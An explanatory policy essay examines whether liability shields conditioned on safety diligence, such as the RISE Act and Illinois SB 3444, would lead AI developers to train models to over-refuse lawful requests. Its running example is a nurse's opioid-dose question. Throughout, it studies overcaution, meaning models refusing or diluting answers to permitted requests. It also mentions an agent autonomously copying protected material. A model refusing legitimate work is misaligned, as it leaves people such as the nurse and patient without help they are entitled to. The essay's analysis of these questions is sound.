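# Would Diligence-Conditioned Liability Shields Push AI Developers Toward Over-Refusal?

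## What a diligence-conditioned liability shield is

A diligence-conditioned liability shield is a legal rule that would protect the developer of an AI model from some lawsuits over what users do with the model, provided the developer can show that it took specified safety steps. Legislators have proposed several versions. The federal RISE Act and Illinois's SB 3444 would require published safety documents, and California's SB 813 would rely on certification. Critics could object that a developer that has to prove its caution in court may train its models to refuse lawful requests, since a refusal looks cautious.

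Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot how much of an opioid painkiller would stop a frail patient's breathing, to check how close a doctor's order comes to that dose. A good answer mostly benefits the patient. The developer gains very little, perhaps a small part of a monthly subscription and some customer loyalty. But the developer cannot see who is typing, and someone who means to poison a relative could ask the same question. If the relative dies, the family may sue for far more than the developer ever earned from nurses. Refusing would avoid that suit, and people rarely sue over a question that a chatbot declined to answer.

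### What the family would have to prove

The family in the poisoning case would probably sue for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. They would need to show that the developer owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the death. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites the standard American summary of tort law, under which anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm owes a duty of reasonable care.

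Safety work already counts in the defendant's favor when a court assesses negligence. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked the host to an embezzlement scheme. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court took OpenAI's extensive efforts to reduce such errors as proof that it had not been negligent. In an ordinary negligence case, a judge or jury weighs the developer's precautions after the event. A shield would instead name the steps in advance and give developers who take them a fixed legal benefit.

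The family might also plead product liability, which makes sellers answer for harm from defective products. A product can be defective because the maker built it wrongly, designed it badly or gave poor warnings. Whether a chatbot counts as a product is unsettled, partly because the standard summary of this area of law describes products as "tangible personal property". In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother whose teenage son killed himself after months of chatbot conversations argued that the company had designed the chatbot defectively. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025) reported that a federal judge let the case proceed in May 2025 because the defendants had not shown at that early stage that free-speech protections barred it.

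The family would have more trouble proving causation. The poisoner committed the crime, and courts hesitate to hold one party liable for another person's deliberate wrongdoing. They impose liability mainly where the defendant could have foreseen the wrong and had some duty to guard against it. OpenAI is relying on this reluctance in a Florida suit whose plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it had no means of knowing about the shooter's plans, and that the law did not oblige it to give any warning that might have stopped the attack.

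Mukherjee and Chang think the causal link is even harder to trace when a model acts with little supervision. In their example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user never asked for the copying and the developer never chose it, so each can blame the system's autonomy. They propose that courts examine how the system works and treat its safety architecture as a stand-in for the standard of care. Liability would then again depend largely on the developer's precautions, without any special statute.

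A developer with no shield therefore still has substantial defenses, but it can lose, and winning can take years and cost a great deal of money.

### Ordinary liability, full immunity and a conditional shield

Under ordinary liability, described above, courts apply general negligence and product law. Under full immunity, a developer would escape claims over a user's misconduct no matter how careless the developer had been. A diligence-conditioned shield falls between the two, because the developer keeps its immunity only if it shows that it took the required steps.

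Lawyers often call this kind of conditional protection a safe harbor. A rebuttable presumption is weaker. The court assumes that the developer took reasonable care, but the claimant can overturn that assumption with evidence. In the poisoning case, a safe harbor would end the family's claim once the developer proved it had met the conditions. Under a presumption, the family could continue, but they would need strong enough evidence of carelessness to overturn it.

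Full immunity for AI developers is best understood as one end of a scale. The recommendation closest to it came from the White House in March 2026. The *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) urged Congress to stop states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models, and it attached no safety condition. The proposal falls short of full immunity because it would still let states enforce general laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* (Tran, 2026) points to another gap in the protection. A chatbot's output comes partly from the developer's design and partly from what the user typed, so the two sides in a lawsuit could argue at length over whose conduct was at issue.

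Immunity is valuable largely because it can end a case early. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, limited that benefit for Section 230, the American law that protects hosts of other people's content. It held in *California v. Meta* that a company that fails to get a suit dismissed under Section 230 cannot appeal immediately. Mike Masnick of Techdirt described the result as turning an immunity from lawsuits into a mere defense against liability. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, predicted that services would respond by taking down more of their users' speech. Cope writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that has long defended Section 230. The prediction is based on the services' incentives and has not yet been tested with data.

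The same point applies to how legislators word a conditional shield. If the shield requires the developer to have published a certain document, a judge can quickly confirm that it did and dismiss the case. But if the developer must have tested its model "adequately", the parties will want internal records and expert witnesses, and the developer may face much of the litigation that the shield was meant to prevent.

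### Why Section 230 may not cover what a model writes

American websites already have close to full immunity for what their users post. Section 230, enacted in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". Someone defamed by a Facebook user can sue the user but not Meta. The protection applies even when the host knows about the unlawful post. This makes the United States an outlier, according to *Facts and Where to Find Them* (2020), a book chapter on content moderation research. Section 230 does not provide immunity under federal criminal law, intellectual property law or sex-trafficking statutes.

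AI developers have trouble fitting under this rule because of the word "another". Congress defined a content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A model that composes a paragraph on opioid doses has created at least part of it. A writer in Reason magazine concludes that the chatbot is itself the content provider.

Judge Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, came close to that conclusion in *Bouck v. Meta* in March 2026. Investors had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after seeing fraudulent ads on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the swindlers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates new text and images from an advertiser's material. The opinion, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) quotes at length, describes a Reuters journalist's experiment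 with the tool. The journalist requested an ad about weekly returns of 10%, and the tool also produced a pitch about escaping life "paycheck to paycheck" through a "proven system", words the journalist had not supplied. Seeborg reasoned that the swindlers had inspired the language but Meta had created it, and he declined to dismiss the case under Section 230.

Seeborg dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, on the same day. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified scam ads, but Section 230 protected Meta because the scammers alone had decided what the ads said. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests one reading of the two cases, in which Section 230 covers text that a model repeats word for word from a user or an index, but not new text.

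*Bouck* is weak support for such a broad rule. Seeborg was deciding whether the case could proceed, so he took the investors' allegations as true. Other judges need not follow his opinion. He ultimately dismissed the investors' claims in June 2026 because a federal securities statute bars state-law suits of that type. Their argument that Meta helped make the false statements had got them past Section 230, but it also brought their claims under the securities statute.

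Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, take the opposite view. They argue that courts should treat a generative tool as neutral because it works the same way whether or not the user has an unlawful purpose, and because its output depends on what the user enters. The argument has some force where a user supplies the substance and the model only tidies the wording, but much less where the model generates a fabricated accusation that nobody requested.

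Chatbot developers have so far avoided asking a court whether Section 230 covers their models' output. When the activist Robby Starbuck sued Google for defamation over false statements from its AI products, Google moved to dismiss the suit without relying on Section 230. It argued only that Starbuck had failed to plead damages, publication to third parties and "actual malice", meaning knowledge of falsity or reckless disregard for the truth (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Judge Meghan Adams rejected all three arguments in July 2026 and let the case continue under established defamation law. OpenAI did not invoke Section 230 in *Walters* either. Tran suspects the reason is tactical, since a developer that invokes the statute risks a ruling that a model's output is not speech at all, and could then lose First Amendment protection too.

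In April 2026 Tran wrote that nobody had yet materially raised Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text. It had already been raised in *Bouck* over advertising copy, but Tran's observation fits the chatbot cases. In August Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still described the statute's reach over generative products as an issue of first impression, one that courts have yet to settle. A German court, whose ruling has no force in the United States, issued a temporary injunction against Google over false claims in its AI search summaries and, as Techdirt reported in July 2026, classified the summaries as Google's own content.

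Ordinary liability is therefore the most likely baseline for American AI developers, and even a shield with demanding conditions would give them more protection than that. But if courts later extended Section 230 to chatbots, the same shield might add almost nothing.

### Over-refusal, over-removal and how to count them

Over-refusal happens when a model refuses a lawful and acceptable request, or needlessly weakens its answer. A chatbot that tells the nurse only to "consult a pharmacist" has over-refused, even if politely. A platform makes the corresponding error, over-removal, when it takes down or blocks lawful content. *Facts and Where to Find Them* reports that platforms commonly err on the side of caution when a complaint exposes them to legal risk, and that some remove whatever a complaint identifies. The chapter also sets out the competing aims of the laws that govern hosts: preventing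 harm, protecting lawful speech and leaving room for innovation. A rule that strongly favors preventing harm can cause unintended over-removal.

Researchers measure these errors in two ways that are easy to confuse. The false-positive rate is the share of all lawful items that a system wrongly removes or refuses. The wrongful share is the share of all removals or refusals that hit something lawful. Imagine a filter that screens 1,000,000 lawful items and 100 unlawful ones, with these results:

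| | Lawful | Unlawful | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Removed | 1,000 | 90 | 1,090 |
| Left up | 999,000 | 10 | 999,010 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,100 |

The filter wrongly removes 1,000 of 1,000,000 lawful items, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Those 1,000 items make up about 92% of the 1,090 it removes. A company could truthfully advertise that its filter spares 99.9% of lawful material even though most of the removals are mistakes.

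The figures diverge because unlawful items are so rare. If L and U are the numbers of lawful and unlawful items, f is the false-positive rate and c is the share of unlawful items that the filter catches, then the wrongful share is fL / (fL + cU). If there were 10,000 unlawful items instead of 100, the same filter would catch 9,000 of them, and the wrongful share would fall to 10% even though the filter treated lawful material the same way.

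This matters for any comparison between platforms and AI models. A researcher who starts from a set of removals can calculate what share of them were wrongful, but can't calculate the false-positive rate without knowing how much lawful material the platform hosted. A researcher who sends a model 1,000 lawful prompts and counts the refusals can calculate the false-positive rate for those prompts, but not the share of refusals in everyday use that are wrongful.

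Errors can also be concentrated in one kind of request, which an average doesn't show. Suppose the items in the table are requests to a chatbot, and all 1,000 wrongful refusals are among 5,000 lawful questions about drug doses. The overall false-positive rate is still 0.1%, but a nurse who asks one of those questions has a 20% chance of being refused.

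## Why a shield could raise or lower refusals

A developer may have to pay for a harmful answer to the opioid question, but the nurse and the patient bear most of the harm from a wrongful refusal. A company that counted only its own costs would therefore refuse nurses too often.

This imbalance, the starting point of the case against diligence-conditioned shields, also exists under ordinary liability. A shield therefore worsens over-refusal only if it strengthens the developer's existing reason to refuse, and some shields would weaken that reason.

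### Collateral censorship

Legal scholars first studied the problem in companies that carry other people's speech. They call it collateral censorship, which occurs when a government threatens one party to control what another party says. Balkin (2018), in *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, credits the term to Michael Meyerson, who used it in a 1995 article. Balkin argues that an internet company under such a threat will block too much, because losing a few of its millions of users barely affects it, while repeated liability for strangers' speech could cripple it. He argues that the company will also tend to remove anything that somebody complains about.

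Balkin does not apply this argument to newspapers. A newspaper is liable for what its reporters write and even for the advertisements it prints, but it chooses and edits that material and so has a reason to defend it.

Fear of lawsuits also silences authors, but Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, argues that a host will suppress more than the author would have withheld under the same law. Authors get things from speaking that hosts do not, such as a reputation, revenge on a company that cheated them or the satisfaction of having warned others. A host mostly gets advertising revenue, which hardly changes when one post disappears. The host also runs a greater legal risk. Someone who accuses an employer of fraud usually knows the facts and can take time to collect evidence, but the host has to judge many such posts quickly. A true report of corporate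 wrongdoing may therefore be among the first posts a host removes, although the public would gain a lot from reading it.

In principle, a user could pay the host to accept the risk. Wu doubts this would work, because nobody can negotiate over every post and a user's promise to cover damages is worth little if the user has no money. Some scholars argue that a host that blocks too much will lose customers. Wu accepts that competition may reduce the problem but not that it will eliminate it, since users often have no good alternative and may not know what the host has blocked.

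The size of the problem depends on how the company earns its money. An auction site loses a possible sale with every listing it blocks, so Wu treats it as a partial exception. Fiala and Husovec (2022), who also tested these incentives in a laboratory, describe another in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*. They consider over-blocking rational where nobody punishes a host for removing lawful material, yet Google has disputed many requests to delist search results under Europe's "right to be forgotten", perhaps because gaps in the results make its search engine worse. A chatbot with a flat monthly fee is more like a host funded by advertising, since one refused question changes its revenue very little. A developer that charges businesses for each answer is somewhat closer to the auction site.

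A theory about hosts may apply to a chatbot developer even though the developer's model writes every word. Wu thinks courts pay too much attention to who "made up" the content and should ask who has a speaker's incentives. On that test, the developer looks a lot like a host, because it has no author's stake in a particular paragraph about opioids and cannot easily check the facts behind the request.

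Wu also limits the theory in a way that helps supporters of a shield. Collateral censorship is a problem because a law written for speakers is applied to companies with different incentives. Legislators can account for those incentives if they write a duty specifically for intermediaries, such as a diligence condition, and Wu would judge that duty on its own merits. Wu notes that Matthew Schruers argued in 2002 for making hosts' immunity depend on good-faith monitoring. However, a developer that fails a diligence condition is again subject to general tort law, which was not written for chatbots.

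Ayres and Balkin (2024) later argued, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, that the usual worry about chilled speech does not apply to AI programs, because programs have no liberty to protect and do not censor themselves out of fear. They would hold the companies behind the programs to standards of reasonable care. They recognize that listeners also have rights, but answer that courts generally give speech the same protection whether they start from the speaker's rights or the listener's.

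That may settle which legal standard to use, but it doesn't help the nurse much. The company that trains the program may fear a lawsuit, and if it responds by training the program to refuse, the nurse gets fewer answers.

### When nobody knows exactly what the law requires

If a shield sets a vague condition, such as "adequate" testing, the developer has to guess what a court will accept, perhaps years before the case. To be safe, it might do more than the law requires, or it might do less and hope to avoid liability anyway.

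*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) works out when each response is likely. Later writers usually cite the article that followed this working paper, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986). In one example, a railroad's sparks may set fire to neighboring fields. The railroad can spend more on preventing sparks, but it does not know how much risk a court will tolerate.

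Let x be the amount of risk the railroad takes, L(x) the damage it can expect to cause and F(x) the chance that a court holds it liable. Its expected legal bill is F(x) × L(x). If it takes slightly less risk, it saves

F(x)L′(x) + F′(x)L(x),

where L′ and F′ are the amounts by which L and F change with each unit of risk. The first term is the reduction in damages, which benefits the railroad only if the court holds it liable. The second is the benefit of being less likely to lose in court at all. Everyone together gains only L′(x), the damage that the precaution prevents. So the railroad takes too much care if F′L is greater than (1 − F)L′, and too little if it is smaller.

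Suppose the railroad has already taken every worthwhile precaution and still expects to cause $10 million of damage. One more precaution would cost $1 million and prevent $1 million of damage, so society would gain nothing from it. The railroad has a 60% chance of being liable, and the precaution would reduce that chance by five percentage points. It would save the railroad $0.6 million by lowering damages and $0.5 million by improving its odds in court. The railroad would therefore take too much care, spending $1 million to save $1.1 million. But if the remaining damage were only $4 million, the precaution would save just $0.8 million, and the railroad would have stopped taking precautions too early.

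Companies are therefore likely to take too little care when they have a good chance of escaping liability whatever they do, or when proper care would leave very little damage to pay for. Calfee and Craswell work through one case in which courts are equally likely to be too strict or too lenient, and companies still take too much care unless the right standard would reduce the risk of an accident almost to zero. Companies that dislike risk tend to take even more care.

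The effect of uncertainty also depends on how courts calculate damages. A railroad that is slightly too careless might have to pay for all the damage from its sparks, or only for the extra damage its carelessness caused. If it pays only for the extra damage, a small breach costs almost nothing, so uncertainty can lead only to too little care. The pull toward excessive caution comes from the large penalty for just missing the standard. A diligence-conditioned shield could easily create such a penalty, because a developer that narrowly fails the condition may lose all its immunity.

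Still, uncertainty need not have a large effect on behavior. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, expect a rational company to respond to greater uncertainty by complying slightly more or slightly less. They think the company loses more from the increased chance that a regulator will disapprove of what it has done, and that this explains why big companies sometimes accept less favorable rules as long as the rules are clear. An AI developer might likewise prefer a narrow shield with a plain checklist to a generous one that depends on "reasonableness".

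A developer could also take more care without refusing more often. For example, it could spend money on telling nurses from poisoners, perhaps by letting hospitals verify their staff. In *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, Luan, Singh and Dai (2026) analyze a theoretical model in which doctors face liability when they follow an AI tool that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group of patients and the treatment turns out to be wrong. As liability rises, the doctors first use the tool less for those patients. At higher levels of liability, the tool's maker invests in accuracy for the group, and the doctors start using it more again. The parallel is loose because liability in this model falls on the doctor, not the developer, but the result is a reason to doubt that more liability always means less help for users.

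### What the developer saves by refusing more

The same reasoning gives a simple test for a shield. Let r be the percentage of lawful but dangerous-looking requests, such as the nurse's, that the chatbot refuses. The developer raises r by making the model stricter. Because the model can't reliably tell who is asking, a stricter model also refuses some poisoners, so refusing more lawful requests can reduce lawsuits.

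Let D be the damages the developer expects to pay under ordinary liability, given its chance of winning the case, including on the ground that the poisoner caused the death. Let q be the chance that the shield fails, for instance because a court finds that the developer did not meet the condition. With the shield, the developer expects to pay qD.

Now suppose the developer refuses one more percentage point of these requests. D changes by D′ and q changes by q′. Both changes are normally negative or zero, so |D′| and |q′| stand for their sizes. Under ordinary liability, the developer saves |D′|. Under full immunity it saves nothing, because it had no damages to pay. Under the shield it saves

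q|D′| + |q′|D.

This has the same two parts as the railroad's savings. Refusing more reduces the damages that the developer will owe if the shield fails, and it may also make the shield less likely to fail. The shield therefore creates more pressure to refuse than ordinary liability only if

|q′|D > (1 − q)|D′|.

The right-hand side is the pressure the shield removes, because the developer will usually not have to pay. The left-hand side is the new pressure from wanting to keep the shield.

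Suppose D is $100 million and falls by $2 million with each extra point of refusals, and q is 0.30. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Legal rule | Change in q from one more point of refusals | Saving to the developer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full immunity | does not apply | $0 |
| Shield | none | $0.6 million |
| Shield | falls by 0.01 | $1.6 million |
| Ordinary liability | does not apply | $2.0 million |
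| Shield | falls by 0.03 | $3.6 million |

If refusing has no effect on q, the shield cuts the pressure to refuse by 70%. If each point of refusals lowers q by 0.01, the pressure is still below that of ordinary liability. It is well above it if q falls by 0.03. The break-even point is a fall of 0.014, which is quite a small effect. (The formula is exact only for very small changes. For a full percentage point, the last saving is really $3.54 million, because D and q fall together.)

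The total damages a developer expects to pay are a poor guide to how often it will refuse, because the decision to refuse depends on how much one more refusal saves. In every version of the shield in the table, expected damages start at $30 million instead of $100 million. The developer would welcome any of these versions, but it could still refuse more requests than before.

Refusals also lose revenue. Suppose each extra point costs the developer $1.8 million in canceled subscriptions, another invented figure. Under ordinary liability, the developer would make the model stricter, because each point saves $2 million. Under a shield where q falls by 0.01, it would not, because each point saves only $1.6 million. If q falls by 0.03, it would, because the saving is twice the lost revenue. But if each point cost $5 million in revenue, the developer would leave the model unchanged under every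 rule in the table, so commercial pressure could make the legal question much less important. The savings would probably also shrink as r rises, because the first refusals would block the riskiest requests.

A refusal can hurt the nurse without reducing the developer's revenue. The nurse may keep the subscription anyway, perhaps because every other chatbot refuses too. The nurse also can't easily pay extra for a risky answer when everyone pays the same monthly fee. Developers that sell to other businesses have more room to adjust their prices. In the theoretical model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), placing liability on the company that supplies an AI model raises the fees it charges the businesses that build on it but doesn't change investment in safety. That result depends on simple assumptions about costs and bargaining, and the model concerns safety spending, not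 refusals. Still, it suggests that a developer might sometimes respond to D by raising prices.

Real values of D and D′ could also be much lower than in the example. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a beginner learns to hack into someone's cryptocurrency wallet, and considers it implausible to hold the developer liable merely for releasing it. Even under negligence law, courts have ruled that car dealers have no duty to check that customers have a valid driver's license. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to stricter forms of liability partly because it takes more account of benefits to other people. A court that recognized how useful dose information is to nurses might not blame the developer for providing it, and refusing would then save the developer little.

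### Two questions to ask about any shield

Whether a shield raises or lowers the pressure to refuse depends partly on which law it is compared with. Nearly every conditional shield adds pressure compared with full immunity, which creates none, but the same shield may reduce pressure compared with ordinary liability. In the example, the shield under which q falls by 0.01 adds $1.6 million of pressure compared with full immunity and removes $0.4 million compared with ordinary liability. A critic and a supporter could therefore both calculate correctly and still disagree because they started from different laws.

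Ordinary liability is the likelier baseline for American chatbots, and Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their models. A shield that rewards testing might correct this, even if it had no effect on refusals.

The effect also depends on whether refusing more helps the developer keep the shield. If the only condition is publishing a safety document, turning away a nurse does little to help, so q′ is close to zero and the shield should lower the pressure to refuse. But such a condition may do little for safety. Krawiec examined American laws that reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance program, found little evidence that these programs prevent misconduct, and argues that many may be for show.

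A shield is more likely to push developers toward over-refusal if its condition involves blocking. Ayres and Balkin propose a copyright safe harbor for AI companies that take reasonable steps against infringement, which could include filtering prompts and outputs. A court would judge the company's overall effort rather than each output, so companies should worry less that a single mistake will forfeit the protection. But filters work by refusing prompts or blocking outputs, and a company might reasonably expect a stricter filter to look like more effort.

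Safety tests could have the same effect. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a comparison of 32 leading AI models in which those with better safety scores also tended to refuse more harmless requests. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.89, where 1 would mean the rankings matched exactly. If a certifier relied heavily on such scores, a developer would have good reason to suspect that extra refusals would help. The correlation does not prove that a developer can raise its score just by refusing more, since models differ in many other ways.

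The developer has to train the model before any court has ruled on the condition, so it acts on its lawyers' estimate of q′ rather than its true value. If the condition is vague, the lawyers may well advise more refusals because refusals are easy to document, even if a judge would later give them no weight.

Refusing more could also make the shield harder to keep. Suppose the certifier counted wrongful refusals against the developer, so that each extra point raised q by 0.01. With the figures above, the developer would save $0.6 million through lower damages but lose $1 million through the weaker shield. Answering the nurse would then leave it $0.4 million better off, before counting any lost subscriptions.

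## Immunity for published safety documents in the RISE Act and Illinois SB 3444

The RISE Act and Illinois's SB 3444 both make a developer's immunity depend mainly on publishing documents, so they should create less pressure to refuse than ordinary liability does. But each bill covers a narrow set of lawsuits, and neither would protect the developer in the poisoning case.

### Which errors the RISE Act would cover

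Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) would make a developer immune from civil liability for "errors" that its AI product makes while a "learned professional" is using it to serve a client. A learned professional must have specialized training, a license, a duty of care to clients and independent judgment in using tools. A licensed nurse would probably qualify, although the family's lawyer might argue that the patient was not the nurse's "client" because the patient had engaged the hospital.

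Suppose the nurse asks about the opioid, the chatbot gives a figure ten times too high, and the patient dies. If the developer had met the bill's conditions, the family could not recover damages from the developer but could still sue the nurse or the hospital for malpractice. Senator Cynthia Lummis wanted this result. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), published by her office, complained that current law exposes developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. She denied that the bill would create "blanket immunity", since developers would have to disclose how their models work and professionals would remain responsible for their own advice.

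The poisoner's case falls outside the immunity for two separate reasons. First, the poisoner is not a professional serving a client. Even a doctor who used a model to murder a patient would not be providing professional services. Second, the chatbot's answer was correct, so it was not an error under the bill. An error is an output that is false, misleading, fabricated, deceptive or incomplete, or a product's failure to do something its developer presents it as able to do. The bill also expressly preserves state-law claims over non-professional use, fraud and knowing misrepresentation. It therefore protects developers from liability for a model's mistakes but gives them almost no protection against liability for downstream misuse.

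### When a refusal might be an error

The definition of "error" includes a "material omission" that leaves an answer incomplete in a way a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. Suppose the chatbot declines to discuss lethal doses, and the nurse, with no time to look elsewhere, gives the patient the doctor's mistaken dose. A lawyer could call the refusal a material omission. If the developer had sold the product for checking drug doses, the lawyer could also argue that the product failed to do what was advertised.

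The argument is weaker for an open refusal than for a diluted answer. A nurse who gets a refusal at least knows to ask a pharmacist, but one who gets a reassuring paragraph without the dangerous threshold may not realize that anything is missing.

This definition does not penalize refusals, because the developer is immune from liability for errors. If a refusal counts as an error, the developer is immune from both the rare lawsuit over a refusal and the likelier lawsuit over a wrong answer. If it doesn't count, the developer stays liable for harmful refusals but is immune from liability for wrong answers, which gives it a slight legal reason to answer. The difference between the two readings is probably small in practice.

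The bill's disclosure requirement could do more to address over-refusal. The developer must give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses. The bill does not define "failure mode", but a tendency to refuse nurses' questions about doses could reasonably be one.

The developer would also have to publish a "model specification". This includes the system prompt (the hidden instructions a model receives before a conversation starts), any "constitution" or similar document that guides its training, and the instructions for human raters whose feedback trains the model. If a developer told its raters to prefer a refusal whenever a question mentioned a lethal dose, a hospital could read that instruction before buying the product. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction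 in writing. The same duties would apply to a company that sells another firm's model under its own brand, so a medical software company could not hide its own instructions to refuse.

### Whether refusing more would protect RISE immunity

The remaining document is a model card, a public technical description of the training data, tests, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. The developer must describe these "as rigorously as or more rigorously than industry peers". Lawyers could dispute what that phrase requires, but it concerns how well the developer describes its safeguards, not how strict they are. A developer with a permissive model and an excellent model card would qualify.

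Under the RISE Act, a developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a new and material failure mode. It loses its immunity only if it misses that deadline and the missing update causes harm afterward. VentureBeat (2025) omitted the harm condition and reported that a developer that missed the deadline would lose the shield. A model card that was 31 days late would not expose the developer to every lawsuit over the product. In Calfee and Craswell's analysis, companies become too cautious when they face a large penalty for narrowly missing a requirement, and the RISE Act mostly avoids this problem, at least for updates.

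The bill would give no immunity for reckless or willful misconduct, and recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A developer that publishes a warning about tenfold dosing errors helps to meet the disclosure condition, but it also gives the family evidence that it knew about the problem. Its lawyers may therefore conclude that the model should refuse all questions about doses.

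The developer could instead correct the errors or state in the documentation that the model is not suitable for calculating doses. The bill does not expressly remove the immunity if a professional still uses the model for that purpose. A clear warning would probably answer most accusations of recklessness, so extra refusals would add little protection.

The bill should therefore reduce the pressure to refuse that comes from professionals' lawsuits, but most of the pressure on a consumer chatbot's developer may come from elsewhere. In the earlier example, the developer saved $2 million for each extra percentage point of lawful requests it refused. Suppose, again with invented figures, that $0.5 million of that came from errors in professional use and $1.5 million from misuse by people such as the poisoner. Even if the RISE Act eliminated the first amount, three-quarters of the pressure would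 remain, and the developer still could not tell the nurse from the poisoner.

In a product sold only to verified hospital staff, the proportions could easily be reversed. The bill might then encourage developers to offer professionals a separate product that withholds less. But hospitals might hesitate to buy it if they would be the only ones who could be sued, much like the doctors in Luan, Singh and Dai's model.

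Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that advised Lummis's office on the draft, tentatively endorsed the bill but had three reservations, according to VentureBeat. Companies might redact too much, 30 days could be too long to wait in a crisis, and a company could choose to accept liability and keep its specification secret. Such a company would remain under ordinary liability, with the usual reasons to make its models refuse requests, and outsiders would learn nothing about its instructions to raters.

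AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), a page from the American Institute of Physics' tracker of science legislation, lists no co-sponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), another tracker, places the bill in the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill was meant to take effect on December 1, 2025, a year ago, and it will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

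### The Illinois shield for disasters

SB 3444 does deal with misuse, but only on a huge scale. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in February 2026. It would shield developers of "frontier models" from liability for "critical harms" if they met its conditions. Frontier models are those that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing.

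A critical harm must involve at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It must also result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, listed the development of such a weapon as a critical harm in its own right, which makes the shield sound broader than it is. A weapon that killed ten people would not qualify unless it also seriously injured many others or caused at least $1 billion in property damage.

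The table shows whether a developer that met all of a bill's conditions would be immune in six imagined cases.

| What happens | RISE Act | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse gets a wrong dose from the model and the patient dies | Probably immune | Ordinary liability |
| The model refuses to answer the nurse and the patient dies | Possibly immune | Ordinary liability |
| A poisoner gets a correct answer and kills a relative | Ordinary liability | Ordinary liability |
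| An attacker uses the model to make a nerve agent that kills 40 people and injures nobody else | Ordinary liability | Ordinary liability |
| The same attack kills 140 people | Ordinary liability | Immune |
| An AI agent acting alone commits a criminal cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property | Ordinary liability | Immune |

The bill would let the families of 40 victims sue but not the families of 140, which is difficult to defend as fair. This difference also limits how far the bill could reduce refusals. When a stranger asks about nerve agents, the developer cannot know how many people a resulting attack would kill. It would still have reason to refuse, because it would remain liable for smaller attacks.

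To earn the immunity, a developer must publish a "safety and security protocol" and follow it before releasing the model. The protocol must summarize how the developer tests for critical harms, what results would count as dangerous and what it does to reduce the danger. It must also describe the developer's use of outside assessors, its cybersecurity, its monitoring after release and how it decides when a model needs further assessment. At release, the developer must publish a transparency report that summarizes its test results and its response to any risks it found. It may redact trade secrets and other proprietary information, which is a looser rule than the RISE Act's. As in that bill, the developer gets no protection if it caused the harm recklessly or intentionally.

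A developer need not publish new documents for a model if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks from one it has already evaluated in a similar way. The bill would also treat a developer with a similar protocol as compliant if it agreed to follow the European Union's requirements under Article 56 of its AI Act, on codes of practice for general-purpose models. An agreement with a federal agency would serve the same purpose if it let the agency test the developer's models and publish information about those already released. OpenAI had promoted this general approach to California Governor Gavin Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025).

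Complying with another state's "substantially similar" safety law would also be enough. California and New York had already passed laws on safety and transparency reports, so a large developer might have gained immunity in Illinois without doing anything new.

None of these alternatives requires a model to achieve a particular score. This matters especially for the federal agreement, because a developer that had to pass a safety test might train its model to refuse more. SB 3444 would only require the developer to let the agency test the model, although a poor published result could still embarrass the developer.

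### Whether a self-written protocol could reward refusals

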